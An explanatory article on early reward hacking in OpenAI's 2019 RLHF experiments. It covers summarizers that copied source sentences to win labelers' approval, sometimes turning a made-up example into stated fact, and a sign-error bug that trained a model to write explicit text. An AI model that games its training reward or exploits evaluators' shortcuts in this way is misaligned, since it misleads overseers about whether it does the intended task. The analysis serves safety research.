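# Early reward hacking in OpenAI's language-model feedback experiments, 2019–2021

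## How OpenAI trained language models on human judgments in 2019

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People compare several outputs and pick the one they like best, and a second network learns to predict their picks. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second network predicts people will prefer. By 2023, RLHF had become developers' main method for fine-tuning large language models before release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of RLHF's flaws.

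OpenAI published its first experiments in training language models on human judgments in September 2019 and a larger follow-up on summarization in 2020. Much of this work succeeded, but the researchers also documented failures. Models that were supposed to summarize copied whole sentences instead, a sign error in the code led a model to produce the worst kind of text described in the labelers' instructions, and models trained too hard against a learned reward wrote text that scored high but read badly. These are early cases of reward hacking in language models, in which a system scores well on the reward used in training but fails to do what its designers wanted.

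### From simulated robots to text

The method began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and robot control without showing them the score. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned a reward from these picks, and the agent trained to maximize it. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The method appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognize behavior they could never write down as a formula.

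Training on human judgments also reproduces the judges' mistakes. Later writers often cite an example from OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which does not appear in the accompanying paper. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to judges watching on a flat screen. The researchers fixed the problem in this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the story from the post. Casper and colleagues credit the experiment to a 2020 work by Victoria Krakovna and others, published three years after OpenAI described it.

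OpenAI explained its move to language in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post announcing the new experiments. The researchers believed that machines would have to talk to humans to learn much about human values, and Atari games and robot simulators don't capture the complexity of language. They were also considering two more ambitious training schemes, debate and amplification, which deal with the reasoning behind people's preferences and require language.

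### Four samples and a choice

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Such a model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

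Here, x is an input, such as a news article, and y is an output, such as a summary of it. The starting model is ρ, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. The policy, π, is the model being trained. It starts as a copy of ρ, and training changes π but not ρ. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains this in terms of ordinary reinforcement learning, where the text so far is the situation the agent faces and each new token is an action.

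For each input, the team sampled four outputs and sent them to labelers at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, who picked the best. The team used four because labelers spend most of their time reading the input, and a third or fourth output adds little time. In an earlier version, labelers rated outputs from 1 to 10. The team dropped the ratings because two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the policy changed.

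People often disagreed about which of four outputs was best. Two of the authors chose the same one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random picks. Labelers agreed with one another 38 percent of the time on positive sentiment and 46 percent on summaries of Reddit posts. The paper's main text gives these two figures as agreement between authors and labelers, but its appendix lists that agreement as 44 percent on sentiment and 38 percent on summaries. The training signal was therefore noisy even when everyone was trying to do the task honestly.

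The reward model r is another copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that puts out one number, r(x,y), for a whole output. The scores become predicted choices through this rule:

P(labeler picks yᵢ) = exp r(x,yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp r(x,yⱼ)

where the sum runs over the four outputs. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is −log P for the output the labeler really picked, averaged over all the comparisons. Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The rule then gives the first output a 61 percent chance. If the labeler did pick it, the loss is about 0.5. If the labeler picked one of the zeros, the loss is about 2.5, and training pushes that output's score up and the others down. Christiano and colleagues had used the two-option version of the same rule, which they compared to Elo ratings in chess: the gap between two scores predicts who wins.

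Ziegler and colleagues printed the reward model's loss without its minus sign. Taken literally, the formula would train the model to give the labelers' favorites the lowest scores. This error in the paper is separate from the sign error in the team's code.

Only gaps between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero or unit. The team set both by rescaling r to have mean 0 and variance 1 on outputs from the starting model, ρ. A score of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above ρ's average.

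### Training against the score

OpenAI trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes outputs with better-than-expected reward more likely, in small steps. A run had two million episodes, each consisting of one input and one output, which was too many for people to label. Even 60,000 labels provided only about one human choice for every 33 episodes, and 5,000 labels provided one for every 400. The reward model scored the outputs that people didn't judge.

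PPO did not maximize r alone. The reward it worked with was

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

The fraction is how many times more likely the policy is to write y than the starting model is. Its natural logarithm, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the KL divergence between the two models, measured in nats. The divergence is zero when the models are identical and grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted per nat, and the whole subtracted term is called the KL penalty.

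The team set β to 0.1 for news articles. If the policy was 22,000 times more likely than GPT-2 to write a given summary, the penalty was about one point of reward, because the natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10. The summary had to be a full standard deviation better to offset that penalty. For Reddit posts, β was 0.03, so the same drift reduced the reward by only 0.3.

On style tasks, the team let β vary during training. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from ρ, which made them hard to compare. The team therefore used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2 percent per update. The target was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for descriptive text. Spread over a 24-token continuation, 10 nats makes a typical token about one and a half times as likely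 as it was under ρ.

Ziegler and colleagues penalized the policy for diverging from the original language model, ρ, for three reasons. The penalty discouraged the policy from settling on a few stock outputs, and it kept the policy near the kind of text for which the reward model's scores were valid. Labelers in the style tasks judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed it in a test, the policy wrote gibberish that still scored well.

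The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

To see why, let q(y|x) be the right-hand side divided by its sum over all outputs, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q into the definition of R and averaging over the policy's outputs gives

average R = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, q)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals q. Perfect training would therefore multiply each of the starting model's probabilities by exp(r/β).

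If two summaries are equally likely under ρ and one scores a single point higher, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1, but less than 3 times as often at β = 1. A low β therefore leaves nearly everything to the reward model, including its mistakes, while a very high β leaves GPT-2 almost unchanged. An output that ρ could never write stays impossible at any β, but an unlikely one can become common if its score is high enough.

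OpenAI first tested the method with an artificial labeler, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews that always chose the most positive continuation. Because the team knew the true reward, they could measure how well training worked. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices from this perfectly consistent labeler, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the true reward. After two million episodes, the policy was still well below the estimated optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

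A reward model trained only on judgments of GPT-2's outputs must later score text from a policy that no longer writes like GPT-2. Christiano and colleagues had already seen a similar problem in the video game Pong. When they collected all their comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues therefore tried online data collection, in which labelers keep judging new outputs while the policy trains, and they retrained the reward model 19 times during the process. This made no visible difference on the style tasks. They considered it necessary for summaries, though they conceded that part of the measured gain might be noise.

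### The four tasks

| Task | Input | What labelers picked | Labels | KL setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Book excerpt | The most positive and happy continuation | 5,000 | Target of 10 nats |
| Descriptive text | Book excerpt | The most vividly descriptive continuation | 5,000 | Target of 6 nats |
| TL;DR | Reddit post | The best summary | 60,000 | β = 0.03 |
| CNN/DM | CNN or Daily Mail article | The best summary | 60,000 | β = 0.1 |

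For the two style tasks, the starting model was GPT-2 with some further training on books. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human judgments to this starting model 88 percent of the time for sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 labels gave no better results than training on 5,000. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a rebuild of OpenAI's released code that matched the original learning curves on the style tasks almost exactly, even though some of the original data was missing. The rebuild did not cover summarization.

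Both datasets pair each text with a reference summary written by a person. On Reddit that person is the author of the post, and quality varies. One reference summary reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". *ROUGE* (2004) introduced the usual automatic score for summaries, also called ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the reference. Because it measures only this overlap, ROUGE can give a high score to a false summary and a low score to a good one that uses different words.

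An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive one puts the content in new words. The simplest extractive method, lead-3, copies the first three sentences. It is a strong baseline for news. On CNN/DM it scored 40.4 on the single-word version of ROUGE, compared with 39.5 for a GPT-2 trained directly on the reference summaries.

### Where a failure can enter

The researchers all knew about reward hacking already. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote, treated it as a general problem. The paper also gave a reason to expect it from learned rewards in particular: a learned reward is a function over so many dimensions that it may have absurdly high values somewhere, and an optimizer may find them. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues then reported reward hacking with reward models in Atari games in *Reward learning from human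 preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, where an agent exploits a flawed reward, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The OpenAI episodes are all reward gaming, because GPT-2 could only write text and had no way to alter the program that scored it.

A reward can be wrong for quite different reasons, and in this method it passes through three stages before it reaches the policy.

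If labelers prefer something the designers don't want, even a perfect reward model will learn the wrong preference. The robot hand and the summarizers that copied are both examples. The labelers aren't necessarily to blame, since they work from instructions the designers wrote.

The reward model is then trained to imitate those judgments. Even if the labelers judge well, it may give high scores to text unlike anything they saw. The garbled, high-scoring summaries in the follow-up paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), are an example. That work used larger models and started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

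Finally, the code can give PPO the wrong reward even when the judgments and the reward model are both fine, as happened with the sign error. Casper and colleagues use a similar division into human feedback, reward model and policy, which has no obvious category for a programming mistake.

Researchers can often locate the fault by showing people the policy's output. If the labelers like it and the designers don't, the problem is in the labelers' judgments. If the labelers dislike output that the reward model scored highly, the reward model has failed to imitate their judgments. If the reward model gives a low score to what the policy has learned to write, the next step is to check the code for bugs.

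In the 2019 evaluation by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers from the same Scale workforce supplied the training choices and decided the final comparisons between models, a practice the paper calls "perilous". A win in such a comparison shows that the reward model and the policy have fitted the labelers' judgments, but not that those judgments were right, and training rewards the policy for exploiting the labelers' quirks. The win rates of 88 and 86 percent on the style tasks come from these comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves. They had also labeled outputs throughout the project, but they were "epistemically uneasy" about publishing their own verdicts and made one exception, a count of how many summaries were accurate.

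## 2019: summarizers that copied whole sentences

The 2019 summarizers learned to copy whole sentences from their source texts. Unlike some summarization systems of the time, GPT-2 had no special mechanism for copying text from its input, and the labelers' instructions never mentioned copying. Ziegler and colleagues found that after training on 60,000 labels, the policy for Reddit posts copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time, and the policy for news articles did so 98 percent of the time. Before training, about 4 percent of GPT-2's sentences on Reddit and 8 percent on news appeared word for word in the source, according to figures in OpenAI's announcement.

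Labelers preferred the policy's copied summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. This worried the researchers, because they had read the reference summaries too and thought those were better.

Each training input was a post or article, cut to 500 tokens, with "TL;DR:" added at the end as a cue to summarize. The policy then generated a summary of up to 75 tokens. Its training did not use the reference summaries, so everything it learned about good summaries beyond GPT-2's original training came from the labelers' choices.

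### A summary beside its source

Ziegler and colleagues printed three randomly chosen examples for each dataset. One is a Reddit post about a disputed vote count. The writer replies to someone who claimed that many votes were counted twice, and argues that nobody yet knows what went wrong. The writer makes up an example to show how the numbers could differ for innocent reasons.

| Reddit post | Policy's summary |
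|---|---|
| Nobody yet knows where the problem lies | Nothing |
| "E.g. The machine shows a tally of 120 votes ..." | "The machine shows a tally of 120 votes ..." |
| Officials reported only 100 votes to the election board | The same sentence |
| The other 20 come from ballots that needed a second scan after an error | The same sentence |
| "No double-counting of votes occurs", but the two totals still don't match | The same sentence, cut off before the end |
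| Someone has to examine the machines to find the cause | Nothing |

The policy copied almost every word correctly but still got the post wrong. It left out the "E.g.", so a made-up example reads like a report of what happened, and the summary states as fact that no votes were counted twice. The person who wrote the post had summarized it by saying that neither side had any idea what the problem was.

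In another Reddit example, the writer enjoyed the early seasons of a television series but thought the last one was terrible. The policy copied four sentences of praise from the start of the post and left out the complaint. The post supports every statement in that summary, but a reader would misunderstand the writer's opinion.

The Reddit policy probably copied more than the 71 percent figure indicates. In its summary of the third post, by a fan of a musician, one sentence copies the original except for the word "complicated", so a count of exact matches would miss it.

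### What made the copying "smart"

Ziegler and colleagues called their policies "smart copiers" because they did not always copy from the same place. To measure this, the team checked how often a summary began with the same three words as its source. This happened in 28.3 percent of Reddit summaries and 77.6 percent of news summaries.

They then looked only at texts with a preamble, an opening that would be useless in a summary. For Reddit, these were posts that began with a word such as "hi", "hey" or "okay", about one post in eight. For news, they were the 297 articles, out of 13,368, with a colon in the first three words. Many of the news openings are probably stray photo captions. *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (2019) describes how captions and titles ended up in the body of CNN/DM articles by mistake and can often be recognized by a colon. The policies copied the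 first three words of texts with a preamble only 0.2 percent of the time on Reddit and 1.4 percent on news.

Ziegler and colleagues cautioned that the policy may not have learned to skip preambles from the labelers. Before any labeling, the starting model copied preambles 0 percent of the time on Reddit and 1.0 percent on news. The reward model may have rewarded copied sentences of any kind, and GPT-2's existing tendencies may have determined which ones the policy picked.

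The same figures weakly suggest that the reward model did not reward all copied sentences equally. On news, training raised the copying of opening words from 10.4 to 77.6 percent across all articles, but copied preambles went only from about three articles in 297 to about four. If every copied sentence had earned the same bonus, copied preambles should probably have become more common too. However, these counts are tiny, and the starting model already tended to begin further down in articles with preambles, so the researchers' caution seems right.

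The copying looks less smart in the published news samples. In two of the three, the policy copied only the first two sentences of the article. In the third, about a new Google phone service, it skipped the first line and copied the next two sentences, leaving out the service's name and price. All three summaries are close to what lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, would have produced.

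### What the labelers preferred

To compare two systems, the team took 1,024 articles or posts and asked three labelers to pick the better summary of each, with the majority deciding. The comparisons also include a supervised model, which is GPT-2 trained to imitate the reference summaries, and a combined model, which is the supervised model after further training on 60,000 human labels.

| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/DM |
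|---|---|---|
| Policy preferred to starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Policy preferred to supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Policy preferred to combined model | 80% | 74% |
| Policy preferred to reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 preferred to policy | 55% | 60% |
| Lead-3 preferred to reference summaries | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 preferred to supervised model | 97% | 89% |

After 60,000 labels and two million training episodes, the policy beat everything except lead-3, a rule that copies an article's first three sentences and needs no training. Labelers rated it slightly below lead-3.

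Some of these numbers may be unreliable. The last two rows are identical in the paper, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake by the researchers. The team also trained most models only once, because repeating a run with human labelers was expensive, and results varied a lot between runs. On Reddit, for example, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time. Lead-3's 55 percent on Reddit could therefore be partly due to an unlucky training run, but the reference summaries lost by far too much for that to explain their results.

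ROUGE, the automatic score for word overlap with the reference summaries, ranked the models differently than the labelers did. Averaged over three versions of the score, the copying policy got 11.2 on Reddit and 28.7 on news, the supervised model got 11.9 and 31.1, and the combined model got 12.5 and 31.6. ROUGE favors models that imitate the references. The labelers strongly preferred the copying policy to the combined model, even though the combined model scored higher on both datasets.

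### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offered for the copying is that it is the easiest way to avoid saying anything false. The instructions for Reddit posts defined a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and counted it as a fault to include information that wasn't in the text. For news, the instructions also ruled out quotations that didn't appear word for word in the article. A labeler could follow these instructions and have no reason to mark a summary down for copying.

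The paper adds that labelers were supposed to penalize redundancy, but the printed instructions don't mention it. The labelers also had about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had judged, and these may have conveyed preferences that the instructions left out.

GPT-2 already copied about 8 percent of its sentences on news. If each of the four sampled summaries had two or three sentences, and the copied sentences were distributed at random, at least half of the comparisons would have included one. Copied sentences were usually true, while much of the rest was invented, so a labeler checking for invented facts would tend to pick a summary that contained copying. The reward model learned this preference, and the policy copied more. Because the team collected labels throughout training, the labelers then saw even more copied summaries in the next round.

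Even a weak preference for copying could have a large effect. Suppose that 8 percent of the starting model's news summaries were copies and that the reward model scored them 0.6 points higher than the others. With the KL penalty the team used for news, the optimal policy would copy about 97 percent of the time.

The researchers then checked accuracy themselves, on 30 texts from each dataset. They counted a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it. The table shows their counts beside the share of sentences each model copied, which is calculated from the figures in OpenAI's announcement.

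| Model | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Accurate, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/DM | Accurate, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4% | 6/30 | 8% | 6/30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 8/30 | 16% | 19/30 |
| Combined | 6% | 11/30 | 30% | 20/30 |
| Policy | 71% | 26/30 | 98% | 29/30 |

The copying policy was by far the most accurate. The paper rounds the policy's accuracy to 90 and 95 percent, though the counts give 87 and 97. With only 30 summaries, the true rate on Reddit could plausibly be from about 70 to 95 percent, but the gap between the policy and the starting model is much too large to be chance. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into false statements.

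Independent work supports the link between copying and accuracy. In *SummEval* (2020), a large comparison of summarization systems, three people who had written about summarization rated summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles from 1 to 5. One of the systems was GPT-2 as Ziegler and colleagues had used it before any training on summaries. It scored 3.40 for factual consistency with the article, the second-lowest of all the systems rated, while Lead-3, which copies the article's first three sentences, scored 4.98.

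In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) asked crowd workers whether sentences from several summarization systems were faithful to their sources. They left out sentences copied from the source, since those were very likely to be faithful. For systems trained on CNN/DM, whose outputs stayed close to the articles' wording, 64 to 95 percent of judgments were "faithful", depending on the system. For systems trained on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries in new words, the range was 39 to 61 percent.

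Summarizers could also be accurate without copying whole sentences. BERTSUM, the system that reached 95 percent, did so on sentences in which 39 percent of the three-word sequences were new. It mostly shortened the article's sentences by deleting words. Systems trained on CNN/DM generally copied heavily, as Durmus and colleagues also found, even though only 1.4 percent of the sentences in the reference summaries were exact copies. One system with a built-in copying mechanism copied 35 percent of its sentences whole, while OpenAI's policy, which had no such mechanism, copied nearly three times that share.

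### Copying as a quick check

Copying is an easy way to be accurate, which can explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries in which GPT-2 made things up, but not why they preferred them to reference summaries that were also accurate. Ziegler and colleagues noticed this gap, and they also suggested that some labelers used copying as a shortcut. A labeler can check a copied sentence by finding the same words in the source, without having to read and understand it as they would to check a paraphrase. Labelers wanted to work fast, and OpenAI's announcement describes the rule they could have followed: "if the summary copies, then select it."

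This explanation depends on the reference summaries being good. The researchers said that they were accurate and captured the overall message better than the copied text did. On news, the outside evidence goes against them. The raters in *SummEval* also preferred lead-3 to the CNN/DM reference summaries, on all four qualities they judged:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
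| Lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Reference summaries | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

Many of the reference summaries were lists of bullet points run together into a paragraph, which made them less coherent. Some contained links or teasers for other stories, and the raters treated these as invented facts. OpenAI's researchers reached a similar view of the CNN/DM references a year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

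The openings of CNN/DM articles are also unusually good summaries. In many articles, the fourth sentence is "scroll down for video", and *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* notes that the three sentences before it are often enough to summarize the whole story. So a careful labeler could easily have picked lead-3 over the reference for most news articles.

The raters seem to have liked lead-3 because the particular sentences it copied made a good summary. They did not reward copying itself. BART, a language model that wrote its own sentences, matched or beat lead-3 on coherence and relevance, while some systems that only copied did clearly worse on both.

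The shortcut explanation is more convincing on Reddit. In two of the three published samples, the reference summary, written by the post's author, states the main point clearly, and the policy's copied sentences miss it. Some other references are jokes that any sensible text would beat, but if clear ones are at all common, poor references alone can hardly explain lead-3's 97 percent win rate.

Length may explain part of it. The policy's summaries were about 55 to 75 tokens long, because the team penalized outputs that didn't end within that range, while a reference summary could be a few words long. A longer summary can cover more of the post. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) suggests checking whether labelers' ratings rise with word count. Ziegler and colleagues reported no such check for these comparisons.

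Copying alone can't explain the labelers' choices. The news policy copied almost everything it wrote, and lead-3 copied the article's first three sentences, so a labeler who looked only for copying would have had no reason to prefer either. Yet labelers chose lead-3 60 percent of the time. The first three sentences may really have been better, or copying may be quickest to spot at the top of the article. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

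### Two standards of judgment

Researchers and labelers also judged the same outputs. On Reddit summaries, a researcher and a labeler agreed 38 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for two labelers and 61 percent for two researchers. Chance would give 25 percent agreement.

On the summarization task, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, so they seem to have shared an idea of a good summary that the researchers did not. If the labelers had merely applied the researchers' standards less carefully, they should have agreed more often with a researcher than with each other. This was the pattern on the sentiment task, where a labeler and a researcher agreed 44 percent of the time and two labelers agreed 38 percent of the time.

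These figures are mixed up in the paper's main text, which hides the pattern by making the labelers look closer to the researchers on summaries than on sentiment.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The 38 percent figure comes from 100 comparisons and has a margin of error of 5 points. All the comparisons used outputs from the starting model, which rarely copied, so they can't show that the two groups disagreed about copying. Hagendorff and Fabi also point out that the researchers, who agreed with one another only about 60 percent of the time, could have used better criteria and training themselves.

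Scale's quality checks were also unlikely to catch labelers who favored copying. Scale first had a few trusted labelers judge outputs from the starting model, and kept the cases where they agreed. It then mixed these test cases with the real work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. A labeler who always picked the copied summary would have had few chances to fail, because the test cases contained so little copying. As training changed the model, the test cases also became easier to distinguish from the real work.

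Labelers had to return labels within about 30 minutes so that training could continue, which made this worse. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices might already have gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they had failed to notice and penalize the behavior. They blamed data quality for the result and planned to collect labels in large batches instead.

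A simple, direct test would have been to show labelers a copied sentence that missed the point next to an accurate paraphrase that captured it, and count how often they chose the copy. Hagendorff and Fabi recommend similar practice rounds, which would include summaries that merely copy and give labelers feedback after each answer. They would also record how long labelers take, to help identify people who don't read the text. Without such a test, it is unclear how many labelers took the shortcut and how often.

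### Whether this was reward hacking

The policy scored well on its training reward but did not write the summaries its designers wanted, which fits the usual definition of reward hacking. OpenAI's researchers came close to describing it that way when they wrote in the paper's abstract that the models may be exploiting labelers' reliance on simple heuristics.

The case against calling this reward hacking is that the policy gave the labelers what they asked for. When labelers compared the finished summaries, they preferred the policy's to the starting model's more than 90 percent of the time, so the reward model had not been giving high scores to text they disliked. If the designers wanted summaries in new words, they never told the labelers. On this view, the designers described the task poorly, and the policy learned the task they described reasonably well.

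Which view is right depends on the instructions, which asked for the important points but not for new words. The opening of a news article often contains those points, and knowledgeable raters liked summaries that copied it, so much of the apparent failure on news is a disagreement about style. The Reddit summaries are a better example of reward hacking. A summary that presents a made-up example as fact, or leaves out the writer's main complaint, fails the labelers' written standard, but labelers almost always preferred the policy's summaries to the writers' own. The three published posts are too few to show how common such failures were.

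The policy wasn't especially good at exploiting the labelers, though. They would have preferred its summaries more often if it had always copied the first three sentences.

The copying kept OpenAI's summaries mostly true. Ziegler and colleagues took some comfort in this, writing that the model "at least does not lie". Later researchers were less willing to count accuracy gained this way as progress. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) compared methods for making summaries more faithful with a baseline that copied just as much. The methods did not consistently beat that baseline, so much of their apparent improvement could have come from copying more. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) also reports that two earlier methods had made summaries more factual mostly by copying more.

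OpenAI's combined model allows a rough version of the same comparison. It received as many human labels as the policy, from people with the same instructions to reject invented facts. But it started from a supervised model that had already learned to paraphrase, and it copied much less. It wrote one more accurate summary out of 30 than that starting model on news, and three more on Reddit. Differences that small could easily be chance, so there is little sign that the labels taught either model to be accurate in its own words.

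## 2019: the sign error that produced the worst possible text

The summarizers copied because labelers preferred copied text. In another episode from the same project, the labelers' preferences were fine, but a bug led the policy to write the text they were supposed to dislike most. Ziegler and colleagues report near the end of their paper that a refactor, which reorganizes code and should leave its behavior unchanged, reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocuous the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

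The policy was being trained on the positive sentiment task. The instructions told labelers to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood that the events implied. They also told labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as "strongly negative" and never choose it, even if it expressed a positive attitude. A cheerful explicit passage should therefore lose to a sad but inoffensive one. A reward model trained on such judgments would give explicit text some of its lowest scores, which would become the highest when the sign was reversed.

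The rule covered all offensive content, and the researchers don't explain why the policy produced sexual content in particular. If the reward model scored every kind of offensive content equally low, the policy should have favored the kind the starting model already wrote most often.

Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement, which describes the accident in almost the same words, includes any samples from the run or gives the size of the model, the length of the run, the value of β or the faulty lines of code. The labeling system is also uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues write that labelers were instructed to give explicit text "very low ratings", but in the instructions they printed, labelers choose among several continuations. The accident may date from when labelers still gave ratings, or the phrase may just be loose wording.

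### Why the text stayed readable

According to the researchers, reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text. To see why it didn't, recall the reward that PPO maximized:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

Their explanation makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R, including the penalty. The most literal reading, that the bug reversed only r, doesn't work, because the intact penalty would have kept the text readable and reversing the penalty as well would have ruined it. They report instead that the first reversal should have led to incoherent text and that the second prevented this. The passage is terse, so reading "the reward" as R is an interpretation, but it is hard to find another that fits the result.

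On this reading, the first error alone would have given PPO this reward:

−R = −r + β log(π/ρ)

The policy would have earned reward for text that labelers disliked, and also for text that the starting model would almost never write. The second error reversed the penalty inside R, so the two errors together gave

−[r + β log(π/ρ)] = −r − β log(π/ρ)

This averages to −r − β·KL over the policy's outputs. The penalty had its correct sign again, and only the labelers' preferences were still reversed.

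A toy example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that the starting model has only four possible outputs.

| Output | Probability under the starting model | Reward r |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.89 | 0 |
| Cheerful text | 0.10 | +1 |
| Explicit text | 0.01 | −4 |
| Gibberish | 10⁻⁹ | −1 |

With the correct signs, the optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), which here is exp(2r), and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Cheerful text rises from 10 to 45 percent of outputs, and explicit text falls to fewer than one in 400,000.

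Reversing only the sign of r changes the multiplier to exp(−2r). For explicit text, the multiplier is exp(8), or about 2,981, which turns its starting probability of 0.01 into a weight of 29.8. Ordinary text keeps its weight of 0.89, cheerful text drops to 0.014, and gibberish remains negligible. The weights add up to 30.7, so the policy writes explicit text about 97 percent of the time.

If all of R is reversed, that formula no longer applies, because moving away from the starting model now earns reward. The policy does best by putting all its probability on a single output. If the starting model writes that output with probability p, the policy earns −r + β ln(1/p):

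| Policy | Reward when all of R is reversed |
|---|---|
| Always gibberish | 1 + 0.5 × 20.7 = 11.4 |
| Always explicit | 4 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 6.3 |
| Always cheerful | −1 + 0.5 × 2.3 = 0.2 |
| Always ordinary | 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

Gibberish earns more reward than explicit text because it is so rare, even though the reward model scores explicit text much lower. A real policy would probably never find an output this rare by chance in two million episodes. It could still get there gradually, because each slightly stranger token would earn a little more reward.

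The controller that raised β whenever the policy drifted past its target would have made this worse. With all of R reversed, a higher β would have rewarded the policy more for moving away, and that drift would have raised β again. At the maximum rate, β doubles every 35 updates, and a full run on the style tasks had almost 2,000 updates.

With both errors in place, the controller and the penalty would have worked normally. The penalty kept the text readable by limiting how far the policy moved from the starting model, but it did little to prevent explicit text because the reward set the direction of the change. If the starting model writes explicit text 1 percent of the time, a policy can write nothing else at a divergence of only 4.6 nats. The team's usual target for sentiment was 10 nats, which would allow the same change even if the starting model wrote explicit text in only one continuation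 in 20,000.

Two sign errors were worse than one. A policy that writes gibberish is useless, but anyone who reads its output can tell that it is broken. OpenAI's policy instead wrote fluent text of the kind labelers had been told to reject, which Ziegler and colleagues called "maximally bad output".

### Implementation error or reward hacking

By a broad definition, this was reward hacking, because the policy presumably did very well on the reward that the code computed while producing text its designers did not want. In most cases of reward hacking, the reward is roughly right for ordinary behavior and the system finds an exception. Here the reward favored bad text from the first update, so the policy did not have to find a loophole.

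Clearer instructions or more careful labelers might have prevented the copying, but only fixing the code would have corrected the sign error. Better labels would have made the result worse, because a reward model that recognized explicit text more reliably would, with the sign reversed, have trained the language model more reliably to write it.

"Implementation error" is therefore the more useful name, and the episode is poor evidence about how often policies exploit flaws in a reward. It does show that a reward model that can steer a policy away from the text people like least can also steer one toward it, since both require the model to identify that text.

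### A cord for labelers to pull

Workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull an Andon cord when they see a problem, which can stop the line. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a similar mechanism that would let any labeler stop a training run, and thought it could have prevented the accident.

The suggestion assumes that labelers saw the policy's output while it trained, as they did in online data collection. In that system, most sets of continuations came entirely from the current policy. If all four continuations were explicit, a labeler still had to choose one, and the choice did not show that all four were unacceptable. A stop button would have let labelers report this.

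It should have been easy to add, because the online system already paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule. The team also needed about 44 percent of the labels it would collect during training by the time a run was a quarter done. If the faulty run used this system, labelers would have had many chances to notice the problem while most of the training lay ahead.

A cord that let labelers stop training would not have helped in the offline experiments, where they finished judging GPT-2's outputs before the policy began to change. It also fits badly with the team's plan to collect labels in large batches between training runs, since labelers would not see the policy's new outputs until the run was over. It would not have stopped the copying either, because labelers liked the copied text.

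An automatic check on the policy's average score from the reward model could have stopped the faulty run during the hours when nobody was watching. That score, measured before any sign reversal, should have fallen well below the starting model's average of zero.

Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement reports that the company built an Andon cord, and the people who later retold the story don't mention one.

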